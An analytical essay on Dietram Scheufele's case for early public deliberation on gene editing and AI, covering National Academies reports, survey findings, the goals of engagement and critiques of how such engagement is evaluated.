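# Dietram Scheufele's case for early public engagement on gene editing and AI

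## How gene editing led Scheufele to argue for early public debate

Dietram Scheufele is a professor of life sciences communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies how people form opinions about new technologies. He sat on the committee that wrote a 2017 report on human genome editing for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine. With various co-authors, most often his Wisconsin colleague Dominique Brossard, he argues that a society should debate the ethics and regulation of a powerful technology before laboratories, companies and interest groups have settled what it is for and how people talk about it. They first made this argument about gene editing and later extended it to artificial intelligence.

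Gene editing changes DNA at chosen places in a genome. CRISPR, a tool first described in 2012, made this much easier. Somatic editing changes the DNA of one existing person, for instance by correcting the sickle cell mutation in a patient's stem cells. Germline editing makes changes that descendants inherit, as when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the DNA of twin girls whose birth he announced in 2018. Either kind can be used for therapy, which treats or prevents disease, or for enhancement, which aims at traits beyond what health requires.

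Public engagement covers any purposeful interaction between scientists or decision makers and members of the public, from one-way information to shared decisions. Much of it is modest, such as an informational public meeting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held about genetically engineered salmon. Deliberation is more demanding. Participants weigh evidence, values and one another's reasons before they reach a judgement, as in the consensus conferences that began in Denmark in the late 1980s. The Danish Board of Technology invited about 2,000 randomly selected citizens to apply and chose 14 to 16 of them for a panel. After a briefing from an expert journalist, the panel questioned experts and politicians and agreed on a report, which the board used to advise parliament.

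### Where upstream engagement came from

Upstream engagement is public engagement held early, while people can still change a technology's uses, rules and public image. The phrase took hold in Britain. Controversies over BSE ("mad cow disease"), genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology had pushed scientists to try first education and then dialogue with the public. In their 2004 pamphlet *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis argued that engagement was about to move upstream because everything tried so far had fallen short.

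The faith in education is known as the deficit model. It assumes that people doubt a technology because they lack knowledge, so more information will win their support. This approach persisted after the fight over GM food. Nicole Krause, a Wisconsin graduate student who wrote with Scheufele, told Hamilton (2021) in *Human genome editing requires difficult conversations between science and society* that some scientists who backed CRISPR had started out with it.

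The case for early debate draws on the history of GM food. In the National Academies' *Public Engagement* (2017), a chapter of the genome editing report, the committee suggested that a lack of meaningful engagement when GM organisms first appeared did irreparable damage to genetic engineering. Its main example is Bt corn, a maize that produces its own insecticide. A public debate about whether the corn harmed monarch butterfly larvae led to a fall of nearly 10 percent in Monsanto's stock, a freeze on approvals by the European Commission, possible trade restrictions by Japan and calls for a planting moratorium in the United States. The committee added that such debates had slowed or stopped crops like golden rice, which could reduce disease from vitamin A deficiency.

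The committee was right to hedge the claim ("one could argue"), since nobody can test whether better public meetings in the 1990s would have changed the outcome. It also counted the damage mostly as losses to the technology and its makers. That is in some tension with a later statement in the same chapter that engagement is not meant to create or increase public acceptance.

With nanotechnology, people had a chance to start sooner. In 2003 the US Congress passed a nanotechnology act that required regular public discussions, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. British organisers went further, according to Miah (2017) in *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement*. In the summer of 2005, Newcastle University and Greenpeace ran NanoJury UK, in which 16 members of the public heard expert witnesses and made 23 recommendations. The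 think tank Demos and Lancaster University then ran four "Nanodialogues" with different mixes of citizens, research funders and companies. Participants in three of them drew up recommendations, and each time they asked for more upstream engagement. It was harder to get anyone in government to act on the results, and Miah lists the weak link to political decisions among the approach's limits. Some people in the field already counted expert inquiries as upstream if the experts consulted widely enough. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement upstream*, interviewed 24 stakeholders about a 2004 nanotechnology report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, and many described the inquiry that way.

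The idea behind upstream engagement predates the term. Marris and Rose (2010), in *Open Engagement*, connect it to David Collingridge, who described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee its social consequences. By the time its harms are clear, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of upstream engagement accept the early uncertainty so that people can still choose how the technology develops. Marris and Rose supported this aim but reported that many people involved in public dialogues doubted the value of the exercises. Organisers often recruited people without strong opinions, described their attitudes, and used the findings to ward off controversy, while the public gained no role in deciding what research to pursue.

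Scheufele uses the word "upstream" himself, though he was somewhat sceptical at first, and it fits his view of when to engage the public better than his view of how. In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, Scheufele (2011) defined "upstream" engagement as engaging the public "early on in the technology or issue lifecycle". He was describing other people's hopes, and most of the paper argues against the method they favoured, the public meeting, because few people come and those who do are unusually interested. In one American deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens meets for a weekend of discussion, only 300 of the 869 people first interviewed took up the invitation, and the five most outspoken members of each group made more than half of the comments. Scheufele granted that small early meetings can help officials spot ethical and legal issues in time to prepare several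 policy options, but he also wanted a lasting infrastructure for balanced debate in the media and in everyday conversation.

### The reasons for going early

Scheufele had already worked out much of his reasoning about the timing of public debate by 2011, when he was writing about nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Gene editing was a harder case for that reasoning because so much of the disagreement about it lies outside science.

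Planners use the term "wicked problem" for a policy dilemma that has no single right answer and that science can inform but not solve. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber set out the idea in a 1973 article, which Scheufele and two co-authors later cited in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In *Societal Debates About Emerging Genetic Technologies*, an editorial for a journal's special issue on gene editing, Wirz, Scheufele and Brossard (2020) applied the term to gene editing and added that no group is uniquely positioned to decide the answer. One of their examples is the gene drive, which spreads a chosen trait through a wild population, such as mosquitoes that carry disease. Ecologists can study what a gene drive might do to an ecosystem. But Wirz and colleagues point out that people also object to "messing with nature" at all, and field trials can't determine whether that objection is right.

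If that is the nature of the dispute, better information will not end it. Scheufele and David Beier, who served together on the National Academies committee, wrote in Scientific American's *Human Genome Editing* in May 2017 that a citizen can agree with scientists that gene editing is safe and still oppose it on moral or religious grounds. Most people with such concerns, they argued, are "neither ignorant nor wrong". Scheufele had survey evidence for this from the earlier controversy over embryonic stem cell research. In 2008 he, Shirley Ho and Brossard found that the relationship between people's scientific knowledge and their support for the research depended on how religious they were. Twelve years later he was still showing a chart of this result as a reminder that scientific literacy often fails to produce favourable attitudes.

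Scheufele's case for acting early relies on framing, which means presenting the same information so that it connects with one set of values or concerns and not another. In a talk that appears in the National Academies' *The Science-Information Climate*, a workshop summary about GM organisms, he gave the example of a 1999 *Washington Post* headline about Bt corn and monarch butterflies, "Biotech versus the Bambi of Insects". Readers already had a picture of Bambi in their heads, and the headline cast biotechnology as the threat to it. In 2011 Scheufele argued that there is no neutral way to introduce such a subject. If nobody else supplies a way of understanding a new technology, he said, interest groups, politicians or companies soon will, and their version then shapes how laypeople and experts interpret everything that follows. He called an established frame "difficult to counter". By October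 2020 he was making a stronger claim, telling the audience of a National Academies talk, *From GMOs to Chimeras*, that once a frame is established in public discourse, "it's virtually impossible to change" (Scheufele, 2020).

That is probably too strong. His evidence in these places is limited to vivid cases, the Bambi headline and a White House adviser whom commentators attacked for trying to rename global warming "global climate disruption". We can't tell from a few frames that stuck how many others were forgotten.

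Even if early frames do last, that alone doesn't justify early public debate. A company could take it as a reason to hire publicists early, and some of Scheufele's own advice to scientists comes close to this. In *The Future of Public Engagement*, Nisbet and Scheufele told scientists that facts never speak for themselves and that they need to frame their messages. Scheufele's 2020 slides list frames associated with public support for science, such as social progress and economic competitiveness, before he grants that frames about morality or runaway science will "justifiably" emerge too. Only the claim about wicked problems turns this into a case for public debate. If scientists have no special authority over the moral questions, they shouldn't set the terms of the debate either, and other people have to join before someone else sets them.

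Collingridge's dilemma remains, and one recent critic thinks it counts against early public debate. John (2026), in *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening*, argues that facts and values are so entangled in novel technologies that good public deliberation about them is very hard. He wants people to deliberate more about mundane medicine, such as cancer screening, and apply the results to high-profile cases.

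### What the committee asked for, and what the public thought

In its 2017 report, the National Academies committee judged existing US arrangements good enough for laboratory research and somatic therapy. It wanted "extensive and inclusive public participation" before clinical trials of editing for any purpose other than treating or preventing disease or disability. It also wanted a continuing reassessment of benefits and risks, with broad public input, before anyone considered trials of germline editing.

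Part of the reason is a gap in American law. The FDA weighs the technical risks and benefits of a medical product, but it has no authority to refuse one because many people find its purpose immoral. Only a legislature could do that, so moral objections need another way to influence policy. The existing channels were passive. For example, a federal advisory committee on gene transfer held open meetings and took comments, which mainly served people interested enough to look for the announcement. The committee also distinguished, as Scheufele had in 2011, between opinion surveys, which can describe a whole population, and engagement exercises, which usually cannot. It admitted that there was limited evidence about which forms of engagement work, and that this evidence came mainly from local and regional projects.

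Scheufele was running his own survey at the time. He, Michael Xenos, Emily Howell, Kathleen Rose, Brossard and Bruce Hardy questioned about 1,600 US adults in December 2016 and January 2017 and published the results in *Science* that August. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Attitudes on human genome editing vary, but all agree conversation is necessary* (2017), about two-thirds of respondents expressed at least some support for therapeutic editing, but only one-third supported enhancement. Support for therapy was almost the same whether or not descendants would inherit the change, at 64 percent for somatic and 65 percent for germline treatment. Support for enhancement fell from 39 percent for somatic changes to 26 percent for germline changes. The committee had set its strictest conditions roughly at the germline, but public support depended more on an edit's purpose than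 on whether it would be inherited.

People who relied heavily on religious guidance in daily life were less supportive of gene editing, and people who knew more about it were more supportive. A single survey cannot show whether knowledge produced the support, as the deficit model would predict, or whether enthusiasts had simply read more. Scheufele stressed that both highly religious and highly knowledgeable respondents strongly favoured public involvement. He said the public was ready and that "the time to have the discussions is now", before the science was ready.

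The agreement is real, but only on a principle, and Scheufele had himself shown that support for public meetings can be broad even when few people speak at them. In a 2001 poll he cited, 88 percent of Americans called town hall meetings a good way for officials to learn what most people think. In a 1995 poll, 8 percent said they had spoken at one in the past year.

### The edited twins and the split between plants and people

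In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose DNA he had edited with CRISPR. *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* in Scientific American describes the immediate international uproar. Less than two years earlier, the National Academies committee had asked for broad public debate before anyone considered a germline trial, and He Jiankui skipped both the debate and the trial. Scheufele saw the episode as part of a larger change. Science, he told Hamilton, had left an era in which people understood the risks of new technology and "decision stakes were fairly low". The case shows that the time for early discussion can run out without warning. It is weaker evidence that discussion would have helped, because He Jiankui worked secretly and illegally, and a consensus conference has no power over someone who does that.

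In the 2020 editorial, Wirz and colleagues observed that scientists had let one technology develop into two separate debates, one about plants and one about humans, with seemingly contradictory ideas of a good outcome. A similar split appears in the National Academies chapter, which treats public controversy over GM crops as damaging to a research field but public debate over human germline editing as a condition for going ahead. Scientists may have good reasons to welcome debate about embryos and dread it about maize, since the stakes differ, but people outside science could still fairly suspect that researchers invite the public in only when it suits them.

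Wirz and colleagues wanted engagement that is "early and ongoing" and "not just done on science's terms". Ongoing debate can correct a bad start, so less depends on the first conversation than if frames were impossible to change. *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing*, a systematic review, found that engagement efforts had increased since 2012. In their 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Scheufele, Krause, Isabelle Freiling and Brossard considered how to do such work well.

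## The 2021 paper on what makes public engagement effective

By 2021, laboratory scientists, social scientists and many other groups had called for broad public engagement on gene editing. In *What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond*, Scheufele, Krause, Freiling and Brossard argued that the people making these calls were unclear about what engagement should achieve, knew little about which methods work when social scientists evaluate them, and hadn't worked out how the results would reach policymakers.

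Hamilton traces the paper to a colloquium on CRISPR that the National Academy of Sciences held in 2019, but the paper's complaint about policy was already familiar from the British nanotechnology dialogues of 2005. The problem has persisted since the paper was published. George (2025), in *Exploring Public Engagement Possibilities for Synthetic Biology*, reports that scientists, developers and policymakers generally support engagement on synthetic biology, but that effective ways of doing it are "few and far between".

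### Seven goals

Scheufele and his co-authors sorted the reasons for engaging the public into seven goals. Calice, Beets and colleagues, including Scheufele, Freiling and Brossard, restated all seven and briefly assessed each in *Public engagement* (2022), a study of university faculty.

The first goal is to avoid controversy and win acceptance for a new technology. Many scientists came to CRISPR hoping not to repeat the fight over GM crops, and Calice and colleagues allow that the motive may be good. But they object that organisers who say little about risks and benefits to keep things calm make deliberation harder and create an ethical problem. The goal is still influential. The Innovative Genomics Institute, a Californian research centre that the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna founded, helped to write a planning guide for researchers, the *Gene Editing & Societal Engagement Toolkit* (2023).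 The toolkit explains the need for engagement by pointing to a widely shared belief in the benefits of gene editing and to the role of "social license" in achieving them. Organisers who start from this reasoning can still listen with an open mind, but it is hard to imagine them counting a firm "no" from the public as a good result.

The second goal is to educate the public. Expecting education to win agreement repeats the mistake of the deficit model, and Calice and colleagues add that attempts to inform people can backfire. In surveys, scientists still give high priority to informing the public and defending science. People do need to know what germline editing is before they can deliberate about it, which is why the Danish consensus panels began with a briefing.

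The third goal is to build democratic capacity through deliberation. People who talk through a hard question with others can become more tolerant and better informed, and their conclusions can help policymakers. This depends on participants being willing to consider information that goes against their views. It also depends on what Scheufele and his co-authors called an "implicit assumption that all relevant voices in society are being heard". That assumption is often false, so the fourth goal is to widen representation by bringing in affected people whom the debate would otherwise miss.

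The last three goals concern how scientists and governments use what they hear from the public. Organisers may seek input on the debates about values that science sets off, including ethical and legal ones, ideally from everyone with a stake. They may try to make innovation more responsible, on the view that scientists owe something to the society that pays for their work. This requires affected groups to advise researchers continuously, which might stop a field from spending too much on developments that nobody needs. Organisers may also want to shape policy directly, for instance through testimony or advice to politicians.

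Calice and colleagues raise no comparable objections to the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh goals, which seems generous. Continuous advice demands a lot from everyone involved, and the goal of shaping policy raises the question of whose advice should shape it. They cite both the Danish consensus conferences and the reports of the US National Academies as ways of bringing expert voices to policymakers, but ordinary citizens wrote the Danish reports, while committees of experts write those of the National Academies. A government that wants to know whether the public accepts germline editing could get quite different answers from the two.

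### One germline decision under each goal

*Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* observes that the purpose of an engagement exercise may largely determine who takes part, how organisers recruit them, what happens and when.

Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to license a first clinical trial of germline editing. The trial would correct the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. The table shows how the ministry might plan its engagement under each of the seven goals.

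| Goal | Whom the ministry invites | What it asks them | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid controversy | Groups likely to object | What would make this trial acceptable to you? | The trial starts without protests |
| Educate the public | Anyone willing to come | Do you understand how the edit works? | Visitors score higher on a quiz |
| Build democratic capacity | A random sample of citizens | What is the best argument against your own view? | Participants can put the other side's case fairly |
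| Widen representation | Huntington's families, disabled people, minority communities | What has this debate left out? | Concerns that were missing enter the debate |
| Seek input on values | People whose moral or religious views conflict | If the edit were safe, would it be right? | The ministry understands which reasons divide people |
| Make innovation responsible | Families and researchers, repeatedly, from the start of the research | Should the money go to editing embryos or to treating people who are already ill? | Researchers change their plans |
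| Shape policy | A panel with a formal remit | Should we license the trial, and on what conditions? | The ministry answers each recommendation in public |

The same event can succeed under one goal and fail under another. If a citizens' panel studies the trial for three weekends and votes against it, a ministry that wanted policy advice has received it, but one that wanted to avoid controversy has made its problem worse. The right way to recruit participants depends on the goal just as much. Random selection is fair to the whole population but can leave out the people with most at stake. Huntington's disease is so rare that a random panel of 16 people would almost certainly include nobody from an affected family.

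Consensus is a popular measure of success, but it fits none of the seven goals well. Some contributors to the germline editing debate say that "broad societal consensus" must come before any clinical use. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, which reports on a study run in South Africa, points out that universal agreement on any aspect of the subject is clearly impossible. If the ministry took consensus literally, it would already have decided against the trial, because any determined group could withhold its agreement indefinitely.

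### Methods, audiences and incentives

Scheufele and his co-authors distinguished three modes of engagement. In public communication, information goes one way, from scientists to the public. In public involvement and public collaboration, scientists and members of the public exchange information and values, and look for decisions that fit both the evidence and those values. For the Huntington's trial, a leaflet would be communication, a hearing at which families questioned the regulator would be involvement, and having those families help write the conditions of the trial would be collaboration.

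The evidence for communication is weakest when the aim is to change minds, for the same reasons that count against education as a goal. Krause suggested that "tailoring communications to people's values would make more sense". That may well be more effective, but messages that appeal to people's values can still be one-way communication.

Hamilton cites research on how people form and change opinions as support for the two-way modes. Earlier studies suggest that people think more critically about their reasons when they have to account for their positions, and that they consider a controversial issue with more nuance when social scientists draw attention to how complex people's values are. Scheufele, Brossard, Krause and others had a grant from the US National Science Foundation to study how such findings might make the debate over CRISPR less polarised.

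These findings are about individual features of a good discussion, which don't guarantee that a public event on gene editing will work. Evaluations of whole events are rarer. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) described the trouble they had evaluating GM Nation?, a large British public debate about growing GM crops commercially. They wrote that rigorous evaluation is difficult, and that this may be why people have rarely attempted it.

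The low turnout and self-selected audiences that Scheufele had described in 2011 were still a problem. He connected them to the failure to reach people with disabilities and racial minorities, and admitted that scientists lack "a long track record" of engaging these communities well. Collaboration could help, since it gives people a reason to come beyond hearing a lecture. Collaborative projects are slow and involve few people, but they may change much more for each participant than a widely distributed leaflet does for each reader.

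Public engagement also needs willing scientists, and Scheufele told Hamilton that there is "very little incentive in academia" for it. The survey figures that Calice and colleagues collected are a bit more mixed. They come from a 2018 survey of faculty at 46 land-grant universities, American institutions founded to serve the public. Duty or personal commitment motivated 85 percent of respondents to engage with the public, and 80 percent rejected the idea that engagement is not a scientist's job. A majority, 54 percent, reported a lack of institutional incentives, but only 27 percent agreed that engagement would not help their careers, while 44 percent disagreed.

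Calice and colleagues then held four online focus groups with 23 faculty members at one midwestern land-grant university in May and June 2020. Participants said that promotion expectations were still a barrier to public engagement. They also thought that junior faculty and graduate students were pushing for change. That is encouraging, but earlier research found that faculty without tenure have the least freedom to spend time on engagement, so it may be hardest for the people who are keenest to do it.

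Brossard and others found that most land-grant faculty considered engagement very important but believed that it mattered less to their colleagues. If so, many of them underestimate how much their colleagues value it. A department might be able to correct that part of the problem at one meeting, while changing the rules for tenure would take much longer.

### The demand for proof

In 2023 Jesse Reynolds, Eric Kennedy and Jonathan Symons asked in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* whether public participation in decisions about science and technology achieves its goals. They found that surprisingly few researchers had studied this. They sorted advocates' aims into three groups: improving decisions, honouring widely held norms about how to make them, and moving power away from scientific and technical elites. They found some ad hoc evidence of progress on these aims, but no robust evaluation.

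Their examples are discouraging. NASA had held public forums about its work on asteroids, and the only independent examination the critics could find was a mention in a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That report only repeated what NASA officials had told the auditors, that the forums gave the agency insight into public views. In New Orleans, citizens had met in large "congresses" to discuss a $14.5 billion plan for the city. Four years later, another scholar found little trace of the congresses online.

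Reynolds, Kennedy and Symons gave three reasons why this matters. Advocates who ask governments to adopt a practice should meet at least a minimal burden of proof. Participation is more demanding than it appears. And people who are already disadvantaged may bear more than their share of those demands.

The 2021 paper anticipates part of this criticism by two years. In it, Scheufele and his co-authors complained that people called for engagement without knowing its goals or whether its methods worked, and they listed seven goals that evaluators can measure engagement against. The list covers better decisions fairly well but has no clear equivalent of taking power from experts, although widening representation might have that effect. The two papers differ more on evidence. Scheufele and colleagues assessed the "likely successes" of different modes of engagement, which amounts to a forecast.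 Reynolds, Kennedy and Symons wanted to know whether engagement had improved an actual decision, which a forecast can't show.

The argument about the burden on participants is harder to answer, and the 2021 goals strengthen it. Widening representation means asking more disabled people and members of minorities to give up their evenings, often for an exercise with no promised effect on policy. Paying them would help, and so would waiting to invite them until someone in authority has agreed to respond.

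The argument about the burden of proof is less convincing if it applies only to the public. Expert committees advise governments all the time, and hardly anyone demands controlled trials of them. If a government must choose between a panel of citizens and a panel of geneticists, it needs evidence about both.

### What researchers have done about germline editing

Many institutions have asked for public engagement on germline editing, so it is a good test of whether better advice has led to better practice. For their review, *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing*, Wendy Geuverink and her colleagues looked for every published study of such engagement from 2012 to 2023. They found 31, none from before 2016.

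Nineteen of the 31 studies were surveys. Four used interviews, four used focus groups, one organised dialogues and three combined methods. Fourteen studies, or 45 percent, reported only how far people accepted or supported germline editing. Another nine also reported some of people's reasons, and eight focused on the reasons.

Scheufele's own survey is among those that measured only acceptance. Under the National Academies committee's distinction between surveys and engagement, most of the studies in the review are not engagement. Most also can't be treated as representative of a whole population, since 27 of the 31 reported biases in their samples, such as too many highly educated or white participants. Nineteen were conducted online and so excluded people without internet access.

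Geuverink and colleagues wanted to know people's values, their beliefs about what is important in life and what policy should therefore aim for. They argue that people form and revise such beliefs by reflecting and by encountering other people's views. If that is right, a questionnaire filled in alone will miss much of what matters. Some questionnaires also settled part of the question in advance. One asked people to assume that germline editing was safe and effective, which helps to isolate moral objections but reveals little about how people would judge a real trial.

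Two studies were closer to what the 2021 paper recommended. In the Netherlands, organisers held dialogues with 804 members of the public and 20 patients and relatives. They adapted recruitment and discussion for children and adolescents, people with low literacy and citizens with a migrant background. In the South African study, 29 people deliberated in online groups and voted in polls. Both exercises were meant to inform policy, as were 16 of the 36 articles that reported on the 31 studies. But Geuverink and colleagues conclude that organisers still need to spell out how engagement would affect society, which is roughly what Scheufele and his co-authors said in 2021. Geuverink's team also wants organisers to design the work with underrepresented groups.

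### The 2025 agenda

In July 2025 Scheufele returned to the subject in PNAS with James Druckman, Kirsten Ellenbogen and Itzhak Yanovitzky. *An agenda for science communication research and practice* starts from the position that science "should not unilaterally dictate individuals' decisions or public policies", though it can often improve both. They propose what they call a collaborative model of science communication. According to *For effective science communication just the facts is not good enough*, on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, the model encourages open public debate, makes room for personal and moral values, gives different voices equal standing and treats uncertainty as a legitimate part of science.

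In the 2021 paper, collaboration was one of three modes an organiser could choose for a particular event. The 2025 agenda recommends it as scientists' general approach to the public. Yanovitzky, quoted in Rutgers' *New PNAS Special Issue Advocates for a Paradigm Shift in Science Communication* (2025), spoke of building relationships with diverse audiences and investing in "a robust communication infrastructure". Scheufele had asked for a lasting infrastructure in 2011, so this part is less new than the university's talk of a paradigm shift suggests. But it does address a weakness of one-off events, because a scientist who has worked with a patients' group for years doesn't have to recruit strangers when a decision comes up.

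As evidence that the old approach fails, the agenda cites an analysis of 819 social media experiments that tried to raise COVID vaccination rates. The messages shifted attitudes by only about 1 percent, according to the Morgridge Institute in Madison, where Scheufele also works. Even so, a cheap message that reaches a hundred million people may still be worth sending. The experiments also tested one-way messages on a subject that was already polarised. Nobody has tested the collaborative model on anything like that scale, so this evidence can't show whether it works better.

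According to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, an article in the same special issue as the agenda recommends changing academic norms, rewarding research done with communities, and developing a workforce with the skills to do it. Yanovitzky added that such research needs to become "more systematic and scientific".

Scheufele described the purpose of public engagement in terms of both gene editing and AI, which he thinks are changing "how we think about what it means to be human". He wants science to stay "at the forefront of the discussions" while accepting that it "alone doesn't determine the outcome". Keeping science at the forefront is in some tension with a model that puts all voices on an equal footing. Geneticists should come first on whether an edit is safe, but by Scheufele's own argument about wicked problems, they have no special claim to lead on whether parents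 may choose it for their descendants.

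## Extending the argument to artificial intelligence

In September 2023 Scheufele, Brossard and their Wisconsin colleague Todd Newman applied the argument to AI in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They opened with decisions that AI might soon make or influence, such as who gets a respirator in a pandemic. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology leaders can explain what AI can do. What it should be used for is a question of values, ethics and fairness, and only a debate among a broad set of people can answer it.
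2. Small meetings of experts miss problems that other people would have raised.
3. Most people want a say in how society uses science, and few trust Congress or Facebook to act in society's interest on AI.
4. AI is producing hard choices faster than democracies can work through them, which leaves a "finite window of opportunity" for good-faith debate.
5. Societies should therefore find ways to hold that debate now and use it to work towards regulation.

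The point about values is almost the same as the wicked-problem argument about gene editing, but the reason for urgency is different. Scheufele had warned that early frames for gene editing would be hard to change, whereas the 2023 article relies on the speed of the technology. Speed is a weaker reason for a deadline than it seems, because each new dilemma the technology produces is also a new occasion for debate. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suggest a better reason. AI research is moving into private companies, whose interests encourage secrecy, so the public may soon find it harder to hear from researchers.

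### The surveys behind the article

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020), which Scheufele, Brossard and Newman co-wrote, reports the figures on public opinion. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,700 US adults online in February and March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. In the survey, 64.6 percent agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and 27.8 percent agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public. When asked about keeping society's best interest in mind as AI develops, 8.5 percent mostly or very much trusted Congress to do so, and 9.5 percent mostly or very much trusted Facebook.

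The full tables show weaker demand for a say than the headline figure suggests. That figure includes 26 percent who only "somewhat" agreed, and the statement was about science and technology in general, not AI. Forty-six percent objected to research without public consultation, and about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed. The article highlighted the two lowest trust scores, but even the highest, for university scientists, was only 23.2 percent.

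The article also counts mild agreement as support for participation but doesn't count mild trust as trust, which leaves out the 26 percent of respondents who "somewhat" trusted Congress. Leaving them out is defensible, since "somewhat trust" was the middle of five options, but it makes the contrast between an eager public and discredited institutions look sharper.

Fewer than 15 percent of respondents considered themselves mostly or very well informed about any aspect of AI the survey listed, such as its uses or its impact on society. They wanted a say before they knew much about AI, and their views may have changed since. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) call public opinion on AI "dynamic" in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

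In 2022 the Wisconsin group surveyed AI researchers with a web questionnaire, although the article says it "interviewed" almost 2,200 of them. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao 2022) describes the survey in detail. In March and April 2022 Luye Bao, then a doctoral student, invited 29,655 US-based researchers who had published AI papers. About 8 percent responded, and Bao analysed 2,199 responses. According to the article, 90.3 percent predicted that AI applications would have unintended consequences, and 75.9 percent did not think society was prepared for the effects. In the 2020 survey of the public, the equivalent figures were 69 and 52 percent.

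The 90.3 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because the question did not specify good or bad consequences, and almost every widely used technology has had some of each. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Wisconsin researchers separated the two in October 2025, 69.5 percent of US adults expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent expected valuable ones. The finding that most researchers think society is unprepared is more informative, though a government could prepare by hiring inspectors as well as by engaging the public.

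Bao's questionnaire contains better evidence for the article's conclusion. When asked who should have a say in any new AI regulations, 76 percent of the researchers included citizens, through mechanisms such as citizen forums. Ninety-one percent included university scientists, 61 percent Congress and 47 percent large technology companies. But respondents could only tick a group or leave it blank, so the results don't distinguish researchers who would give citizens a veto from those who would only let them comment.

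Researchers rarely bring up public involvement unprompted. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world what worried them most about AI. Only 0.1 percent of the 3,718 answers concerned a lack of public involvement in governing it. People can support public involvement without its absence being their greatest worry, but the 76 percent probably includes many who don't feel strongly about it.

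### The Asilomar argument

The article's main example of a small meeting that overlooked important issues is the 1975 Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California. Scientists and policymakers met there to decide the future of recombinant DNA research, which transplants genes from one organism into another. The public had very little input. Scheufele, Brossard and Newman think wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and that society might then have avoided the unaffordable prices of today's CRISPR-based treatments for sickle cell disease. The FDA approved the first of these treatments in December 2023, and its makers set a US list price of $2.2 million.

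A lot would have had to go right over those 48 years. Citizens in 1975 would have had to worry about the price of treatments that did not yet exist, and the conference would have had to turn that worry into a recommendation. Congress or the insurers would then have had to act, because the conference's scientists could agree on safety rules for their own laboratories but had no power over drug prices. The resulting rule would have had to survive decades of changes in American health policy and not discourage companies from developing the treatment.

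A wider group would quite plausibly have asked who could afford the results, since people ask that about most medicine. The authors offer no evidence for the later steps in their argument. They quote Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relation between science and society, on the danger of failing to ask "the right questions, the ones people care about". But asking the right question doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the answer, as the organisers of the British nanotechnology dialogues found in 2005.

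Drug prices are also an odd example for an argument about a closing window, because a society can change them late. Congress could limit the price of sickle cell treatment next year, regardless of what anyone said at Asilomar. A decision that nobody can now reverse would have been a better example.

Scheufele and his coauthors see the same pattern in AI. In 2017 another small group of experts met in Pacific Grove to write principles for AI research. In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer was about to hold the first of a series of forums on AI risk with technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

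O'Donovan and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether AI experts overlook issues the public would raise. They gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public and compared the two groups' answers. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on the benefits. Among the public, 36 percent did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers.

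This comparison is limited because the researchers came from 92 countries and a fixed list can't reveal harms that nobody thought to include. Still, it suggests that a group of AI researchers would identify the public's main fears but mostly miss its doubts about whether AI is worth having. A group of executives might do worse, since researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

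### How far AI resembles gene editing

Scheufele treats AI and gene editing as the same kind of problem. In his slides for a 2026 talk, *Trusted Science in a Polarized, Uncertain World?*, he cites the 2021 paper on CRISPR as guidance for subjects "from brain organoids to optogenetics and AI". He told the Morgridge Institute for Research in 2025 that scientists are good at answering technical questions about risks and benefits, "but these are not the questions communities are asking". He said communities ask what the science means for their identities and their fears about the future.

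AI does raise disputes about values. One of Bao's examples is PredPol, a program that used an earthquake-prediction algorithm to forecast crime, on the assumption that crimes follow one another like aftershocks. Engineers can check how accurate the forecasts are, but whether the police should then send more officers to places they already patrol heavily is also a question of fairness. Still, the public may want more technical discussion than Scheufele's remark implies, since respondents in the October 2025 survey wanted 57 percent of the debate on AI policy to focus on science and 42 percent on the public's values.

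The comparison is weaker for institutions. An American researcher needs the FDA's permission to start a gene therapy trial, which creates a fixed moment for public views to count, but a company can generally release a new chatbot without asking anyone. AI also has uses in so many fields that Bao doubts whether people can simply copy arrangements from gene editing, such as a global observatory that tracks ethical debates and policy responses. Medicine also has long-established professional duties to patients, while AI developers have no comparable tradition.

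Companies' control over AI matters even more for Scheufele's case. Several of the goals in the 2021 paper assume that scientists can change their plans after listening to the public. A university geneticist often can, but an engineer at an AI company may agree with everything a citizens' panel recommends and have no authority to do any of it. A majority of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. If they are right, a public dialogue on AI needs executives and regulators more than it needs scientists.

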